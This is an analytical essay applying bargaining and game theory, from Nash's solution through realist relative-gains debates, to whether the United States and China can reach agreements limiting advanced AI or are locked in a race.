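# Zero-sum and positive-sum bargaining, and the chances of international agreements on AI

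## What makes a bargain zero-sum or positive-sum

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, a bargain is zero-sum when one side's gain is always the other's loss. It is positive-sum when at least one possible deal leaves both sides better off than no deal. Economists and mathematicians worked out the distinction in the 1940s and 1950s, and political scientists have since applied it to war, trade and arms control. It now matters for artificial intelligence because governments, above all those of the United States and China, have to decide whether to limit the most advanced systems together or race each other. A treaty could appeal to both sides only if the bargain is positive-sum, and they would still have to find it, sign it and keep it.

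### Why strict opponents have nothing to negotiate

*Zero-Sum Games* (Bacharach, 2018) defines a game by three features: each player has a choice of actions, the players have preferences over the outcomes of their combined actions, and all know one another's preferences. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. It covers whatever the player cares about, whether money, safety or standing, so when two states dispute a fixed amount of land, their payoffs need not add up to a fixed amount.

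A two-player game is zero-sum when the two payoffs add to zero in every outcome. A game whose payoffs add to any other fixed total is equivalent, because subtracting that total from all of one player's payoffs makes the sum zero without changing that player's preferences. Zero-sum games are therefore also called constant-sum games.

Suppose the payoffs always add to 100, and that without a deal side A would get 60 and side B 40. This pair of numbers is the disagreement point. A deal that gives A 65 leaves B with 35, so B does better by walking away. Any deal that gives one side more than it would get without a deal gives the other side less. Tossing a coin between two proposals doesn't help, because the average payoffs also add to 100. The only deal that neither side would refuse gives them the same 60 and 40 they would get without one, so there is, as Bacharach puts it, "nothing for them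 to cooperate about".

### Nash's bargaining problem

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which founded game theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern could determine what a game was worth to its players only for two-person zero-sum games. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash asked what a bargain was worth to two parties who can both gain by agreeing, such as an employer and a union.

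Nash draws a bargain as a graph, with one axis for each side's payoff and a point for every possible deal. The sides can also agree to choose between two deals by lottery, so the set of possible deals includes the straight line between any two points and has no dents or holes. Nash sets both sides' payoffs at the disagreement point to zero, so every payoff measures a gain over having no deal. The deals that give both sides more than zero make up the bargaining zone. Its outer edge is the Pareto frontier, where no other deal would help one side without hurting the other.

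Nash's own example has two men, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. These are their goods and what each good is worth to each man:

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
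| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

If Bill swaps the book for the pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. That deal is in the bargaining zone but short of the frontier, because a bigger trade would leave both men better off. If Bill gives Jack the book, whip and bat in exchange for the pen, toy and knife, Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4. If Bill also gives Jack the ball, the gains become 12 and 5. Both of these bigger trades are on the frontier, but Bill prefers the first and Jack prefers the second.

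Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The product is 14 × 4 = 56 if Bill keeps the ball and 12 × 5 = 60 if he gives it up. No other trade has a larger product, so Bill gives up the ball.

The rule follows from three conditions that Nash places on any reasonable agreement. Bargainers do not settle on a deal when another would be better for both. When the situation is symmetrical, they gain equally, which is how Nash expresses equal bargaining skill. And if they would choose a certain deal from a wide set of options, they choose it again when some of the other options are removed. The units of each side's payoffs are arbitrary, so one can rescale them until the deal with the largest product of gains sits at the point (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add to more than 2, since some mixture of that deal with (1, 1) would have a product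 above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the two sides and has one edge on the line where gains add to 2. If every deal in the square were available, the first two conditions would make (1, 1) the agreement. By the third condition, bargainers still choose (1, 1) when only some of those deals are available.

Nash assumes that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Governments do not reliably meet any of those conditions, so the product of gains is more useful as a benchmark for a fair split than as a forecast of what negotiators will sign.

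### Common and opposed interests in the same deal

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, Schelling (1960) treats the zero-sum game as an extreme case. He thought two sides' interests would be completely opposed only in a war of extermination. Two enemies who would both rather avoid a ruinous war, or keep one limited, have something to bargain about.

Schelling uses Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty to illustrate how far two sides' interests can conflict or coincide. The two men are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty wins a prize when they choose the same station and Holmes wins it when they don't, their interests conflict completely. If both win whenever they meet, their interests coincide and their only difficulty is guessing the same station. Bargaining resembles a third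 version, in which both win something by meeting but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another. Schelling calls this a mixed-motive game, a category that includes wars, strikes and negotiations.

Every deal on the frontier also divides the gains, so the parties' common interests can't be separated from their opposed ones. Bill and Jack cannot agree to trade without also settling who ends up with the ball. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister then writing a book on disarmament, who had always known that enemies could have interests in common but had assumed that these were separate from the interests that divided them. The Open University's *Forms of interdependence* describes the same problem in climate talks. The United States and China may both want emissions to fall, but anything China does is something the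 United States need not do, so an argument about a shared benefit becomes a zero-sum argument about the burden.

Schelling notes that pure conflict ends as soon as one side can threaten damage or offer compensation, and that two purely opposed disputes, taken together, usually leave room for a deal. Suppose A and B are dividing ten units of one good and ten of another. A values each unit of the first at 3 and each unit of the second at 1, and B's values are the reverse. If they bargain over either good alone, one side's gain is the other's loss. Splitting both goods equally gives each side 20, but if A takes all of the first and B all of the second, each gets 30. Combining the disputes fails to help only when both sides weigh them in the same proportion.

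In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, McKersie and Walton (1991) use "integrative bargaining" for this kind of problem-solving, which enlarges the joint gain. They use "distributive bargaining" for competitive behaviour that aims to influence how the parties divide limited resources. The book first appeared in 1965 and, according to Walsh in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, is based on close study of transcripts from labour talks. Schelling had already drawn much the same distinction, between the "efficiency" and "distributional" sides of bargaining. An insurer is working on the efficiency side when it finds that a client would rather have cash than a repaired car, and that cash would cost the firm less. Haggling over the price of a business with only one interested buyer belongs to the distributional side.

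In practice, finding the best trade conflicts with bargaining for a larger share of the gains. Bill and Jack can find the best trade only if each learns what the other wants, but once Jack knows that the pen is worth 10 to Bill, Jack has an incentive to ask for more than a book in return.

### Four standard games

Much of the writing on international agreements uses games in which each side either cooperates, for instance by holding back from an arms build-up, or defects. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, used these games to ask when states cooperate without a higher authority to enforce their promises. In the table below, A's payoff comes first in each cell, and payoffs range from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

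| Game | Both cooperate | A defects, B cooperates | A cooperates, B defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Deadlock | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If mutual defection is the disagreement point, both players can gain from a deal in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, though the deal differs between the games.

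In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. If both keep quiet, both get light sentences. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both confess, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and end up with payoffs of 2, 2, when they could have had 3, 3 by keeping quiet. A promise alone won't fix this, since each would still gain by breaking it, so a deal has to make cheating visible and leave the cheater worse off.

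Repetition can discourage cheating. When the same parties expect to meet again, cheating today puts later cooperation at risk, and Oye cites experiments in which cooperation rises substantially under repeated play. This works only if each side can tell cheating from compliance and can respond in kind. Later rounds must also resemble the present one, which they would not for the victim of a successful surprise attack, for example. Cooperation can also unravel if everyone knows which round is the last, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. Oye doubts that this matters much between governments, which seldom know which round is the last.

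The stag hunt is named after hunters who have surrounded a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter eats lightly and the others go hungry. Nobody wants to cheat on a partner who is cooperating, and people defect only because they fear somebody else will. A deal must therefore reassure each side that the others will cooperate. Inspections would still be useful, mainly to let each side show that it is cooperating.

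In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Both prefer every other outcome to a crash, so more deals are acceptable than in the other games, and the two sides fight harder over which one to choose. An agreement has to settle who gives way, or get both to swerve. Oye warns that repetition may make matters worse, because a driver can refuse to swerve now to frighten the other into swerving next time.

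Deadlock leaves no room for a deal on mutual restraint, because the sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Oye's example is an arms race that both superpowers would rather run than stop. One side with that preference is enough to rule out the deal. Deadlock is still not a zero-sum game, because both sides in the table prefer 3, 3 to 2, 2, and they need no treaty to get it. Oye relays the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that anyone who sees states in conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why they missed a shared benefit.

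Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021) classify games like these by splitting the payoffs into a cooperative part and a zero-sum part. If the numbers in the table are read as quantities, one simple way to do this is to credit each side with the average of the two payoffs and treat the rest as a transfer from one side to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shared part falls from 3 to 2.5 when one side defects and to 2 when both do. A lone defector is tempted because it takes 1.5 from its partner, which outweighs its loss of 0.5 from the shared part. In chicken, the shared part is 3 whether one driver swerves or both do, so the only conflict over those outcomes is about who swerves. In deadlock, the shared part rises with each defection.

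States can sometimes change the game they are playing. Oye reports Robert Jervis's argument that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the gains from cooperation grow relative to the gains from exploiting the other side. A state can help bring about this change by buying defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, because it then has less to gain from a surprise attack and its rival has less to fear.

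### Fixed prizes and hard agreements

Bargaining over a fixed quantity can be positive-sum if fighting over it would reduce the total left for the two sides, though people often assume it is zero-sum. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives an example in which two sides must divide $100. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is therefore better for both than fighting. An agreement leaves them with $100 in total, while a fight leaves them with $60, and they are bargaining over the $40 difference. Fearon's larger question is why states sometimes fight even when such agreements are available.

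The example assumes that each side cares about how much it ends up with. If each cared only about its lead over the other, the two $20 costs would cancel out and the game would be zero-sum again. This is why theorists who stress relative gains expect little from treaties.

A positive total doesn't guarantee a deal. The Open University counts an interaction as positive-sum when the gains outweigh the losses, even if one state gains and the other loses. If one state would gain 10 and the other would lose 4, the loser has no reason to sign unless the winner gives it more than 4 in compensation. If the winner can't compensate the loser, or can't be trusted to, there is no bargaining zone.

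Agreement can be hard even when the bargaining zone is wide. Whatever deal the two sides consider within it, at least one of them would accept worse terms if pressed, and both know this, so in Schelling's phrase "There is no resting place." The way to win is to make your own retreat impossible. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. The seller, seeing this, can take $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller has meanwhile made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have been happy with a price in between. Schelling thought that national negotiators often do something similar when they rouse public opinion at home against any concession, and that they run the same risk that the other side cannot give way either.

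## The view that states competing for power gain little from deals

Realism, the school of thought that treats international politics mainly as a struggle for security and power, holds that states have a reason to refuse deals that would benefit both sides. Because no higher authority protects states from one another, a condition realists call anarchy, a state that gains less from a deal has no protection if its rival later uses the difference to threaten it.

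### Why a state would ask who gains more

Kenneth Waltz gave the argument its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wrote that insecure states that could both gain from cooperating must "ask not 'Will both of us gain?' but 'Who will gain more?'" If they divide the gain two to one, the state with the larger share may use it for "a policy intended to damage or destroy the other". Even if neither state is aggressive now, uncertainty about what the other will want later is enough to discourage cooperation.

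Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this passage against Robert Keohane, Robert Axelrod and other "neoliberal institutionalists". They accepted that states live under anarchy, but thought that repeated dealings and international institutions could deter enough cheating for states to cooperate. Grieco answered that even a deal everybody keeps can endanger a state if a rival gains more from it. Inspections may prove that the rival is complying, but they can't stop it from pulling ahead.

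Grieco thinks that all states fear falling behind, and calls them "defensive positionalists". In a passage that the Open University quotes in *Relative gains*, Grieco writes that "states are acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities". Some scholars had taken realists to mean that every state wants the highest possible rank, or a growing lead over its rivals, but Grieco thinks this is true of only some states.

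Several of Grieco's examples involve friendly states, between which one would expect the fear to be weakest. The studies Grieco cites suggest that a plan for European monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany took too much of the gain. The European Monetary System, which replaced it, aimed for a better balance, and Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to persuade them to join. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation for most of the 1950s and 1960s and dropped its opposition when it worried less about getting a satisfactory share of the gains from trade with Sweden.

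These cases are weaker evidence than they look. A government that cares only about its own gain will also complain about its share, because complaining may get it a larger one. The cases show that governments argue about how to divide gains, which nobody in the debate denies, but not that a government would give up a gain of its own just to keep a partner from getting a bigger one.

### How much concern it takes to block a deal

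Suppose a state gains x from a deal and its rival gains y, and let r be the weight, from 0 to 1, that the state puts on relative gains. It then values the deal at

(1 − r)x + r(x − y) = x − ry.

The state values a deal at its own gain minus r times the rival's gain, and accepts the deal if the result is above zero. At r = 0 it cares only about its own gain, and at r = 1 it cares only about its lead over the rival.

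Suppose a deal gives side A a gain of 6 and side B a gain of 4, and r is the weight each side gives to the other's gain. B values the deal at 4 − 6r, which is 4 when r is 0, 1 when r is one half, and 0 when r is two thirds. Above two thirds, B refuses the deal even though it would gain 4. A values the deal at 6 − 4r, which is at least 2 for any r up to 1, so A always accepts. Waltz's two-to-one split fails at a lower r, once r passes one half. If A and B each gain 5, both value the deal at 5 − 5r, which is positive for any r below 1.

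At r = 1, A values every deal at x − y and B values it at y − x. These values add to zero, so the game is zero-sum and the two sides have nothing to negotiate. When r is below 1, concern for relative gains narrows the bargaining zone but does not close it. The table below shows this narrowing when the two sides are dividing 10 and have the same r. The second column gives the matching value of k, Grieco's measure of the same concern.

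| Weight r | Grieco's k | Share of the 10 that a side must exceed to accept | Value of an equal split to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 1 | no finite value | 5 | 0 |

Grieco values a deal at the state's own gain minus k times the gap in the rival's favour, or x − k(y − x). Dividing by 1 + k changes the units but not the state's choice, and gives x − [k/(1 + k)]y, so r equals k/(1 + k). In the example, B gains 4 and its rival gains 6, so the deal is worth 4 − 2k to B, which refuses it once k passes 2. Grieco holds that k varies with the relationship but is above zero even between allies. However large k gets, r stays below 1, so the formula never produces a fully zero-sum game, and even two very fearful states would accept an equal split.

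The formula is also less strict than Grieco's prose, as Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism*. Grieco writes that a state will stay out of a deal if it expects its partners to gain more, even if that means giving up large gains. Lieshout imagines a state that would gain 25 while its partner gained 60. Under Grieco's stated rule the state would refuse, but with k at 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it would accept. The stated rule would hold for every uneven deal only if k were infinite, and nothing in the European cases suggests that k is that high.

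Lieshout also objects that Grieco overlooks what happens without a deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain more from an alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. The formula can account for this if gains are measured from the disagreement point. Suppose A and B would each lose 100 if they failed to agree, on top of forgoing the 6 and 4. The deal is now worth 106 to A and 104 to B, and B accepts it unless r exceeds 0.98. A large danger can therefore make uneven terms tolerable even to a state that cares a lot about its relative position, provided the danger threatens both sides about equally.

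Compensation can also make a deal acceptable. If A gives B 1 of its 6, the split is equal and both sides accept at any r below 1. Grieco gives examples of such side-payments. Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry, and West Germany ran "offset" programmes to reduce the United States' foreign-exchange costs from its military commitment in Europe. However, a lead in military technology is much harder to share out afterwards than money.

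### Two states or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, supposes that states do seek relative gains and finds that this can prevent a lot of cooperation between two states. In the stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. If we treat the payoffs used earlier as quantities, mutual cooperation gives each side 4, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves its partner with 1. If both states put weight r on relative gains, mutual cooperation is worth 4 − 4r to each, and defecting alone is worth 3 − r. Defecting alone is therefore better once r passes one third, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. For Snidal, this is a good reason to treat anarchy between two states as a prisoner's dilemma.

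Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Suppose the game is repeated, and each state threatens to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, the threat works if each round matters to the states at least half as much as the one before. With r at one half, each round must matter at least 80% as much. In the stag hunt, the same r gives the two states only a fairly weak temptation to cheat, so about 33% is enough.

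With more than two states, the effect is weaker still. Suppose a third state, C, stays outside the deal and gains nothing, and B compares its gain with the average of the other two. A gains 6, so the average is 3, and B values its own gain of 4 at 4 − 3r. That is positive even at r = 1, because B gains more on C than it loses to A. If B refuses, it also risks A and C making the deal without it.

This depends on C being left out. Snidal's model has two states cooperate while others stay outside, and CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations* criticizes this restriction. The deal might instead produce something C can enjoy without contributing, such as a cut in pollution. If C gains 6 from it, the average gain of B's rivals is again 6, and B refuses once r passes two thirds, as it did when A was its only rival.

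It also depends on B caring about C. If B gives A nine tenths of its attention and C one tenth, its limit is about 0.74, not much above two thirds. The number that matters is how many rivals a government fears, which can be one even though there are nearly two hundred states. Snidal accepts that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter far more than the rest, as the United States and China do in advanced AI.

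### When a lead is dangerous

So far we have treated r as a fixed part of what a state wants. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that a state's concern with relative gains comes from the constraints it faces. When force is a usable option, a rival's larger gain today may help that rival win something by force later, so the gap matters. The same states can ignore the gap and cooperate when they would lose more by fighting than they would gain.

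Economists reason about firms this way, according to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a political scientist's restatement of Powell's argument. They assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and explain differences in behaviour by the market it is in rather than by different desires.

The same can happen in the deal worth 6 to A and 4 to B. Suppose B cares only about its own wealth, but A could later use its lead to seize 5 from B. The deal would then leave B worse off by 1, so B refuses, as a state with r at five sixths would. If the attack would cost A more than 5, A's lead is harmless, and B, whose goal hasn't changed, accepts the deal as if r were zero.

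If Powell is right, it makes little sense to ask how much states care about relative gains in general. Their concern should fall when defences improve or war becomes more destructive, and the same two states may care a lot in one period and little in another. The concern also varies in Lieshout's model, for somewhat different reasons. States there are most sensitive to gaps in gains when they are close together and similar in strength, especially if the international system is hard to predict. When one state is far stronger, it has less to fear from the other's gains, and the weaker state is reluctant to start a conflict.

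*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further and treats all gains from dividing a disputed good as relative, following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. On this view, when China and India reaffirmed the existing state of their contested border in 1993, India got less land than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed was a separate "dividend". This is a fair description of the land, but if both governments value avoiding another war, they can both gain from a settlement that transfers no land.

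### Why a zero-sum world could not be tragic

Realists often describe great-power politics as a tragedy, as John Mearsheimer did in the title of his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. A truly zero-sum world could not be tragic, because a tragedy requires an outcome that everyone involved would have liked to avoid, and in a zero-sum game any outcome that is worse for one side is better for the other.

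Suppose two states each spend 10 on weapons that cancel out, and let r be the weight each state gives to its rival's losses relative to its own. If r is 1, the rival's loss fully offsets each state's own, so neither is worse off for having raced and neither has a reason to want a treaty. If r is below 1, both are worse off by 10 × (1 − r), and a deal to make equal cuts would help both. A realist who regrets the waste of an arms race is therefore assuming that r is below 1 and that both states could have gained from a deal.

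Even when both sides could gain from arms control, a deal may achieve little. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. States can use weapons to deter an attack, take territory, or improve their position in other disputes. But a state that pays for weapons to deter its rival benefits less from peace, so war becomes relatively more attractive to it. The rival then has to arm more heavily to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival as well. The two states can agree to limit this competition, but only as long as neither would do better by attacking. Fearon calls this condition the "war constraint".

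In many theories of arms races, peaceful states arm because they are uncertain whether the other side wants their territory. In Fearon's model, states arm wastefully even without that uncertainty, so reassurance about each other's aims would not be enough to stop them. Arms control can still bring gains, but they are limited by how tempting an attack would be at lower levels of arms.

### Grieco's answers and the conditions that matter

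Grieco replied to Snidal and Powell in a published exchange among the three, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that the assumptions in Snidal's model allowed Snidal to avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without those assumptions. The proof supports Snidal on the mathematics, but it doesn't show how many rivals a real government worries about. Grieco's case is much stronger for two dominant powers than for a large trading system.

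Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of concern about relative gains. Dependence is plausibly one of them. The Open University describes how one state in a lopsided relationship can threaten to cut off something the other needs, and says that both China and the United States have long worried about access to oil. A state could fear that kind of pressure even if military force were unusable, so it could still have a reason to count its rival's gains. Powell's reply discussed the merits of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Powell and Snidal both presented their work as building on elements of realism and neoliberalism, and by then the argument was largely about when relative gains matter.

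Even a strong concern for relative gains may slow cooperation without ending it. Ebina (海老名, 2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス*, models governments that repeatedly choose negotiators to bargain for them. However much the governments care about relative gains, repeated talks can eventually bring them to the Pareto frontier. But when the concern is strong, each round brings only a small improvement, and the governments have less incentive to keep negotiating. Long negotiations with small gains in each round are therefore compatible with a positive-sum bargain, though a government facing a fast-moving threat may not have time for them.

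Realists have a stronger case than their critics when two states of similar strength are each other's main rival, coercion brings few losses, and the gains from a deal are easily turned into military power that cannot be handed back. Their case is stronger still if one side could eliminate the other, since the loser could not retaliate later. The critics have a stronger case when several rivals matter, attacking brings heavy losses, failure to agree would hurt everyone, or the side that gains more can compensate the other. Grieco accepted that realism could be tested where it is strongest, and suggested that neoliberals who wanted to prove their theory superior study military dealings between East and West.

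## The view that the AI race has one winner

The realist argument is strongest when a state could use its gains to leave a rival permanently unable to compete. Many American officials and technologists think advanced AI will make this possible. They fear what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. If such a lead is possible, the winner's advantage matters most to the United States and China. This is how much better it is to reach advanced AI first than to have the rival do so. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. When it is close to 1, the two governments have very little to negotiate about.

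The Trump administration has made winning the aim of its AI policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration described "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicted that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (excerpted by the think tank CNAS in *Noteworthy*, 2025). In January 2026 War Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in a memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Al Majalla in *From development to doctrine*). Alignment means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, President Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

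The Action Plan itself claims much less than a decisive advantage. A country can set technical standards without dominating the world, and many of the benefits that the plan promises, such as new drugs and materials, don't depend on China going without them. The plan compares the AI race to the space race, but the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon in 1969 and remained a nuclear superpower for another 22 years. Showing that AI has only one winner takes a further argument, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made at length in 2024.

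### How a small lead could become permanent

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research, so that each generation would build the next one faster, a process known as an intelligence explosion. A country that was slightly ahead would pull further away, because its better systems would also be better at AI research. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" could leave one country with systems far beyond human level while its rival had only roughly human-level AI.

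The paper *2028* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies similar reasoning to computing power. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of its chips. As models do more of the research, extra chips also let the lab run more AI researchers. Anthropic thought the United States might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it stopped Chinese labs from getting around its restrictions.

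The view also assumes that a lead in AI would turn into military power. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The two sides had similar numbers of troops and tanks, and Aschenbrenner credits the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, produced a century of military progress in a decade, a lead of two or three years could give a country the same advantage.

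Nuclear weapons would normally protect the loser, since even a much weaker state can retaliate with them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove this protection through sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that mass-produce missile interceptors. A leading state that could disarm its rival could also stop it from ever catching up. If that state were a dictatorship, it would also have little to fear at home, because robotic soldiers and police would not join a coup.

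### The arithmetic of pure rivalry

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a formula for a state's security in such a race:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The rivalry coefficient ψ is above zero. It resembles the weight r on relative gains, but it can exceed 1. When it does, the rival's AI threatens a state more than the same amount of the state's own AI protects it. The two sides' total security is (1 − ψ) times their combined capability. When ψ is 1, this total is always zero, so no agreement can make both sides more secure.

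Suppose each side can either race, which adds 5 to its capability, or pause, which adds nothing. The table shows how a side's security changes.

| ψ | Both pause | Both race | Races alone | Pauses alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +2.5 | +5 | −2.5 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +5 | −5 | Zero-sum |
| 1.5 | 0 | −2.5 | +5 | −7.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Racing leaves a side 5 better off than pausing, whatever ψ is and whatever the rival does, so both sides race in every row. A mutual pause would be better for both only when ψ is above 1. When ψ is 0.5, racing makes both sides more secure, so they would turn down a mutual pause. When ψ is 1, a mutual pause would leave both as well off as racing does.

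Catalini and colleagues call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but when ψ is 1 this doesn't follow from the formula alone. It follows from their added argument that safety work slows capability growth, so each rival does the minimum, even though the world would be better off if both did more. The security formula leaves out the danger of an accident, and a government that feared one might want a treaty even with ψ at 1.

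### Why the leader refuses and the follower cheats

A country whose better systems speed up its research expects to gain more from a race than its rival does. Suppose the leader would add 6 to its capability and the follower 4, with ψ at 1. Racing then raises the leader's security by 2 and lowers the follower's by 2. A mutual pause would cancel both changes, so only the follower would welcome it. If the leader did pause, the follower could gain 4 by continuing in secret, which gives the leader a second reason to refuse. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China, according to Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed called this a "zero-sum mindset".

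Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty was "fanciful" even if both governments feared an accident. Any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also see how much it could gain by reaching superintelligence first. A state might keep to a treaty for years and then rush to build superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner calls "breakout". A cheater that won a decisive advantage this way would not have to fear retaliation.

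*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports this view with a mathematical model of a race that offers a large prize to the winner and little to anyone else. In the model, verification, in which each side checks on the other, slows the race during development but makes the breakout stage less stable. Under enough competitive pressure, the players deploy their systems as fast as they can even though they expect a loss on average, because they prefer a small chance of controlling the first system to coming second with no chance.

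On this view, the agreements worth having are those the winner can dictate. Aschenbrenner hoped that an alliance of democracies would build a "healthy lead" and use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Anthropic wrote that safety talks with China would go best while the United States had a large advantage, and wanted tighter controls on chip exports to secure that advantage. But if the Chinese government expected the winner to dictate terms, it would have one more reason to race.

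Some people who think that leads compound are still open to a deal in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for labs to slow down together and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China, according to Garekar. *2028*, an earlier Anthropic paper, also warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. If there is no finish line, a side that cheats on a deal has to worry about what its rival will do next.

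### Whether a lead can be held

So far the American lead in AI models has been short. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months in June 2026 and warned that the US could lose it through too much regulation, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

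The lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects several estimates from the autumn of 2026. About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips it makes itself. China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as America's Nvidia, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

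America's large advantage in chips has produced a puzzlingly small lead in models. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Because extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionally, this might make the American lab about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. It would then do nearly 23 months of the Chinese lab's work in a year, adding almost 11 months to its lead. AI did less of the research in earlier years, so we shouldn't expect past gaps to have grown that fast, but Epoch AI's figures show little sign that the lead has been compounding at all.

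Anthropic explains the short lead by saying that Chinese labs get much of their progress from the United States. They smuggle in American chips, use others in overseas data centres, and train their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Stealing a model could close the gap immediately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies are generally thought to reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level means they can keep out a well-resourced state. The evidence so far is consistent both with advantages in AI not compounding and with this one failing to compound only because the United States didn't stop the leaks.

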